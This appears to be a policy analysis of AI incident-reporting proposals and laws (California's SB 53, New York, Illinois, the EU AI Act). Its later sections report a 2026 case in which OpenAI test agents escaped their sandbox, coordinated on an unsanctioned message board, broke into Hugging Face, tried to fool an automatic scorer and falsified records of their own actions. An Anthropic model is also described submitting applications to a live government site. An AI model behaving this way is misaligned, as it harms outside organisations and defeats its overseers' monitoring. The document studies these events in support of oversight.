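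If the developer then discovered someone using the system to prepare an attack on an electricity substation, it would have to notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency would coordinate any emergency response and could later investigate, with access to logs and some access to the model's internal workings. Unlike the transport board, it could order safety changes, both at the company that reported the incident and at others.

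Ortega argues that the OECD's test, whether an event "could plausibly lead to" harm, is hard to apply in a hurry. For instance, a developer's on-call team may include nobody who understands water plants. Claims written in advance give the team something definite to check. They also cover some near misses without requiring anyone to judge how close the harm came. Nuclear plants already report this way. In 2024, one reported that its secondary containment, which helps stop radiation escaping after a meltdown, had been out of action for eight hours, although there was no sign of a meltdown.

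A developer can reduce its reporting duty by claiming less, a weakness Ortega acknowledges. To prevent this, the government could review each case before release and insist on broad claims, such as that the system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. But broad claims would bring back some of the vagueness the scheme was meant to remove. Ortega also leaves open how much evidence it takes to weaken a claim. If a developer claims that its safeguards resist jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around them), every successful jailbreak could be reportable.

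The scheme is also narrow. It would not have covered the Rite Aid case, and it applies only to systems that are already public. GovAI wants to include incidents during training, testing and internal use as well.

### Cost, blame and trade secrets

Dixon and Frase wanted reporting duties to be proportionate, but they did not exempt small companies or give them a shorter form. Ortega's scheme applies only to frontier developers, who can best afford to comply, but it would be expensive for the government, which would need experts who can attack a model to find its weaknesses. Croxton and colleagues would keep the burden low with a form that allows a lot of detail but requires little.

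Fear of blame is a harder problem. In a survey cited by Wei and Heim, 72 percent of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if lawyers could not obtain the reports for use in court. Companies that fear lawsuits may also keep fewer records, so a badly designed reporting law could leave investigators with less evidence. Dixon and Frase hoped that a voluntary option would reduce resistance to mandatory reporting, but they proposed no protection from liability. The problem is worse in Ortega's scheme, because in each report the developer tells the government that one of its own safety claims now looks weaker.

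GovAI proposes trials of safe harbours, which would give some legal protection to companies that report early and candidly. The protection should probably cover only the report itself, so regulators and victims could still prove their case with other evidence. Full immunity would let a company escape responsibility by confessing.

Croxton and colleagues have the most practical way to protect trade secrets. Only government agencies would see sensitive system details, and contributors who let the hub share a redacted version of their report would get better access to everyone else's. Ortega's agency could see far more, but only during an investigation. CSET's template requires technical documents with every report, however minor, and Dixon and Frase don't say who may read them. Wei and Heim note that manufacturers have used confidential settlements and court orders to hide dangerous defects,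 so although a company's technical details may deserve protection, it should not be able to conceal that its product hurt someone.

Too many reports could still overwhelm any of these systems, and CSET's is most at risk because it covers every sector and has no severity threshold. Pesticide and nuclear regulators filter reports at several levels, so that national or international bodies receive mainly those with wider lessons. A federated AI system could do the same, with sector regulators handling minor incidents and passing severe or unfamiliar ones to the central authority.

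## 2025 and 2026: the laws that followed and the Hugging Face breach

CSET's design would probably produce too many reports, while the laws that three American states have enacted since January 2025 could produce almost none. They require reports only from the developers of the largest models, and only for a very narrow class of events. These laws developed separately from CSET's proposal. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced California's SB 53 on 7 January 2025, the same month the CSET brief came out, and later versions followed the recommendations of a state working group.

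### Three state laws

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a general-purpose model. They must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The statute's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, lists four kinds of critical safety incident:

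- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that determine how it responds), or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury
- a frontier model's use of deception against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

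"Catastrophic" means a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police rather than the Office of Emergency Services. The ordinary report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but does not have to.

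Members of the public can report through the same portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page describes as confidential. The office must review developers' reports but does not have to review the public's. Developers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, but from 2027 the office must give the governor and legislature an anonymised summary each year.

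Legislators narrowed the bill to satisfy opponents, according to *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. They limited some categories of critical safety incident to events that caused harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They therefore left most near misses out of the law as a political concession.

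New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares frontier AI rules up to June 2026. By then, Illinois had approved SB 315, which also requires outside evaluation of models, a requirement that California and New York dropped from their bills. The three states set different reporting deadlines, but *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) found that they define a critical safety incident identically. Any gap in California's definition therefore also exists in the New York and Illinois definitions.

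AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (October 2026) compares the three laws and calls mandated transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good argument for reporting, but it only works if the important events meet the threshold that triggers a report.

### Europe's two duties

The EU AI Act has one reporting duty for models and another for systems. Under Article 55, providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". This duty has applied since August 2025, a year before the European Commission could enforce it. The Commission has published a template for these reports. It has also made clear that filing one is not an admission of wrongdoing, as act legal's *Serious incident reporting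 under the EU AI Act* notes. That should reduce some of the fear of blame that discourages reporting, though it falls well short of a safe harbour.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, to report incidents to national market surveillance authorities. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026). The reporting duty is presumably postponed too, since Article 73 applies only to providers of those systems, but the EU AI Act's *Article 73* page still gives a starting date of 2 August 2026.

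The European definition of a serious incident is much broader than California's. It includes a single death or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a case like Rite Aid's might qualify. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) warned that the Act leaves many of the definition's terms vague or undefined. The table compares both laws with the CSET design.

| | CSET design | California's SB 53 | EU AI Act |
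|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any AI incident or near miss | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
| Near misses | Mandatory | Only certain kinds of deception by a model | Outside the definition |
| Contents | Nine components | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether internal use was involved | For models, relevant information and possible corrective measures |
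| Recipient | A body outside the company, within a federated framework | Office of Emergency Services | AI Office for models; national authorities for high-risk systems |
| Investigation | Independent agency for significant incidents | The office reviews reports | No independent investigation required |

### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a public platform for AI models and datasets, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI said the agents responsible were its own. The company had been testing how well its models could hack, with some safety filters switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents got out and attacked Hugging Face without being told to. One of the models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available to the public, and another was unreleased.

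Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion without OpenAI's help, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. OpenAI took several more days to connect the attack to its own testing.

The most detailed account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. It found that about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact with one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, whereas early reports had described an attempt to steal the answers to the test. Many of the agents had been mistakenly given impossible tasks, and agents joined the attack despite recognising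 that it was outside their assignment.

### Why the breach "did not meet the threshold"

At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported the remark but not Snow's legal reasoning, most of which is easy to reconstruct.

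The rule on model weights does not apply because it requires a death or bodily injury, and nobody was hurt. The rule on catastrophic harm comes closer to applying because it covers cyberattacks carried out without meaningful human oversight, but the known damage was far below the $1 billion threshold. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the ordinary sense of the words, but SB 53's rule on loss of control of a frontier model requires a report only if someone is injured.

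The remaining category, deception, is the only one that doesn't require harm. Arnold and Llerena considered its conditions in July, when little about the breach was public. They thought the agents had arguably deceived OpenAI, but could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. They thought the exclusion for evaluations probably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking rather than deception. The hardest condition to meet was that the behaviour "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk", since the breach had injured nobody and cost little compared with the disasters the law describes.

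The law excludes evaluations only in its deception category, and only when the test is designed to elicit the deception. KQED overstated this exclusion when it reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

Snow's answer was defensible on 10 August, but METR's report, published 16 days later, made it doubtful by considerably strengthening the case for filing a report. The agents had extensively researched how to falsify or delete the records of their own actions, because they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. In about 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated, they had succeeded in falsifying part of the record, though only in small trials. This looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring, although one could still object that the agents meant to fool a scorer, not the security staff. The question of catastrophic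 risk also remains open, but the agents achieved things together that they could not have achieved alone, which suggests that tests of single agents may underestimate the danger.

A developer should not have to settle such questions before it reports. Arnold and Llerena point out that the law requires the developer to already have the information that a report is supposed to produce. They would make model theft and loss of control reportable even when they cause no harm, and would base the wider trigger on whether an event is likely to change the government's or the public's understanding of the risks. Unexpected behaviour or a failure of safeguards could qualify. That trigger is vague too, and companies in other industries have exploited vague triggers. It would therefore need the rulemaking power that Arnold and Llerena also recommend.

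Dixon and Frase wrote eighteen months before the breach, so applying their definitions to it takes some inference, but the result is fairly clear. The breach was at least a near miss, because agents with access to another company's systems could have done much more damage than they did. It was an incident if unauthorised access counts as harm. The OECD's definition, which Dixon and Frase adopted, includes harm to property, and their template includes economic and reputational harm. Hugging Face had to spend time and money removing intruders from its systems, so "incident" seems the better description. OpenAI would have had to report the breach under either classification, because the CSET design makes reporting mandatory for both.

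It is less certain whether EU law required OpenAI to report the breach. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, GovAI reports, but that does not prove it had to. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* argues that the Act's reporting duty has important limits, and that regulators will need to interpret it in light of its purpose to keep similar events from going unreported.

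A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law was not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. That is sensible in general, since the state's AI safety office would learn little from the theft of a company's payroll data. But in this case the company's own models attacked another organization while they were being tested and were outside the company's control. A law on frontier AI safety is too narrow if it doesn't cover such an event, whatever the legislature intended.

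### What METR could examine

The breach also tested CSET's other main proposal, an independent investigation agency, because OpenAI voluntarily let outsiders investigate. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits. They analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files, and spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. OpenAI did not pay for the investigation but provided roughly $400,000 worth of free use of its models.

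Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from this work, so voluntary access has value. METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming. But the investigators depended on the company for their evidence. OpenAI had picked the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion. After the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI supplied a much broader set, and the investigators substantially revised their report. They could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and made unavailable even to its own researchers.

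OpenAI also set the dates under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. By its own account, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May, and they went on compromising its infrastructure after 13 July. The parties agreed on seven questions, one of them added at OpenAI's request, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour. The agreement left out:

- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
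- how far the agents had compromised security
- how the behaviour arose in training
- whether it was part of a wider pattern
- whether OpenAI's own investigation and planned fixes were adequate

A safety board would want answers to all of these questions before recommending anything, and METR wanted some of them too. According to The Decoder, METR had said in July that a full investigation of AI misbehaviour should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the causes. METR expected such an investigation to take weeks or months.

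The best evidence for an independent agency is in one of METR's footnotes. METR acknowledges that its investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR stands by its conclusions, and there is no sign that it hid anything important. But an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for future access is in a weak position to criticise it.

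Arnold and Llerena made a similar argument in comments that Common Dreams quoted. They want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony and bring in outside experts such as METR. Like Dixon and Frase, they cite the National Transportation Safety Board, which has subpoena power.

Even with legal powers, a government board would need its own reliable tools to read as much text as METR faced. Most of the transcripts were so long that METR relied heavily on AI agents to read them, and those agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled its investigators.

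The records may also be incomplete. According to OpenAI, by 19 July agents had gained enough access to the system holding the message board that they could probably have edited or deleted its contents. On 20 July, OpenAI collected the copy that METR used. METR thought serious tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out. Companies therefore need to keep records where the agents under investigation cannot reach them, but no state law specifically requires this. LaRoche (2026) observes in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* that the state laws do not specify what evidence developers must keep or what investigation should follow a report. GovAI wants rules on what data to preserve and better ways to trace an agent to the developer responsible. Better tracing could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it knew that an AI had attacked it but did not know whose AI it was.

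### Calls for change since the breach

OpenAI's leaders opposed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter bill by Wiener that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, but after the breach they publicly called for California to strengthen SB 53. Wiener's emphasis changed too. He told KQED in July that SB 53 was still a strong law, and later told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the breach. Wiener is not a neutral judge of his own bill, but SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, which might have found weaknesses in OpenAI's testing earlier.

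Newsom's office replied that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The statute provides for annual recommendations on updating its definitions, starting by January 2027, but only those that determine which models and developers the law covers. The recommendations don't extend to the definition of a critical safety incident, so the legislature would have to take up that problem on its own initiative. The legislature advanced another bill, SB 813, on independent verification organisations, according to CSIS's *METR Investigates OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident and California Legislature Advances IVO Framework*.

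California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and on 16 November 2026 the state sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A lawsuit can force a company to produce evidence that METR never saw, but it is a poor substitute for incident reporting because it comes months later and gives other developers a reason to admit as little as possible.

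Anthropic and Meta have also disclosed that their systems gained unauthorised access to outside organisations, and Mission Local cites a Reuters report linking OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which OpenAI had not disclosed. SB 53 did not cover these events either. In October Anthropic revealed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to a live State Department website after failing to load the practice form it was supposed to use. The department processed none of them. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, and the White House's demand for immediate disclosure followed.

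That demand is not law, and IAPS's *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, a policy analysis of the breach, notes that no federal rule requires developers to report on internal models or incidents. In October, three federal agencies published practices for preparing for and responding to incidents, but Hoefer describes the practices as voluntary. In Congress, the bill closest to CSET's plan proposes a cyber and AI review board. Legislators also proposed an "AI Kill Switch Act" in response to the hacks, according to Faegre Drinker's *The White House's Gold Eagle Initiative Scales Back* (2026). If the federal government adopts a reporting rule at least as strict as California's, SB 53 allows the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with the federal rule instead, even if no report goes to the state.

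In November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a paper on how to implement SB 53. Ziosi wrote it with a dozen co-authors, led by Scott Singer. It calls the law a critical first step and advises California to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. It also counts how to sort incoming reports among the early choices that will shape the system for years. Michael Chen, one of the co-authors, now works at the Office of Emergency Services.
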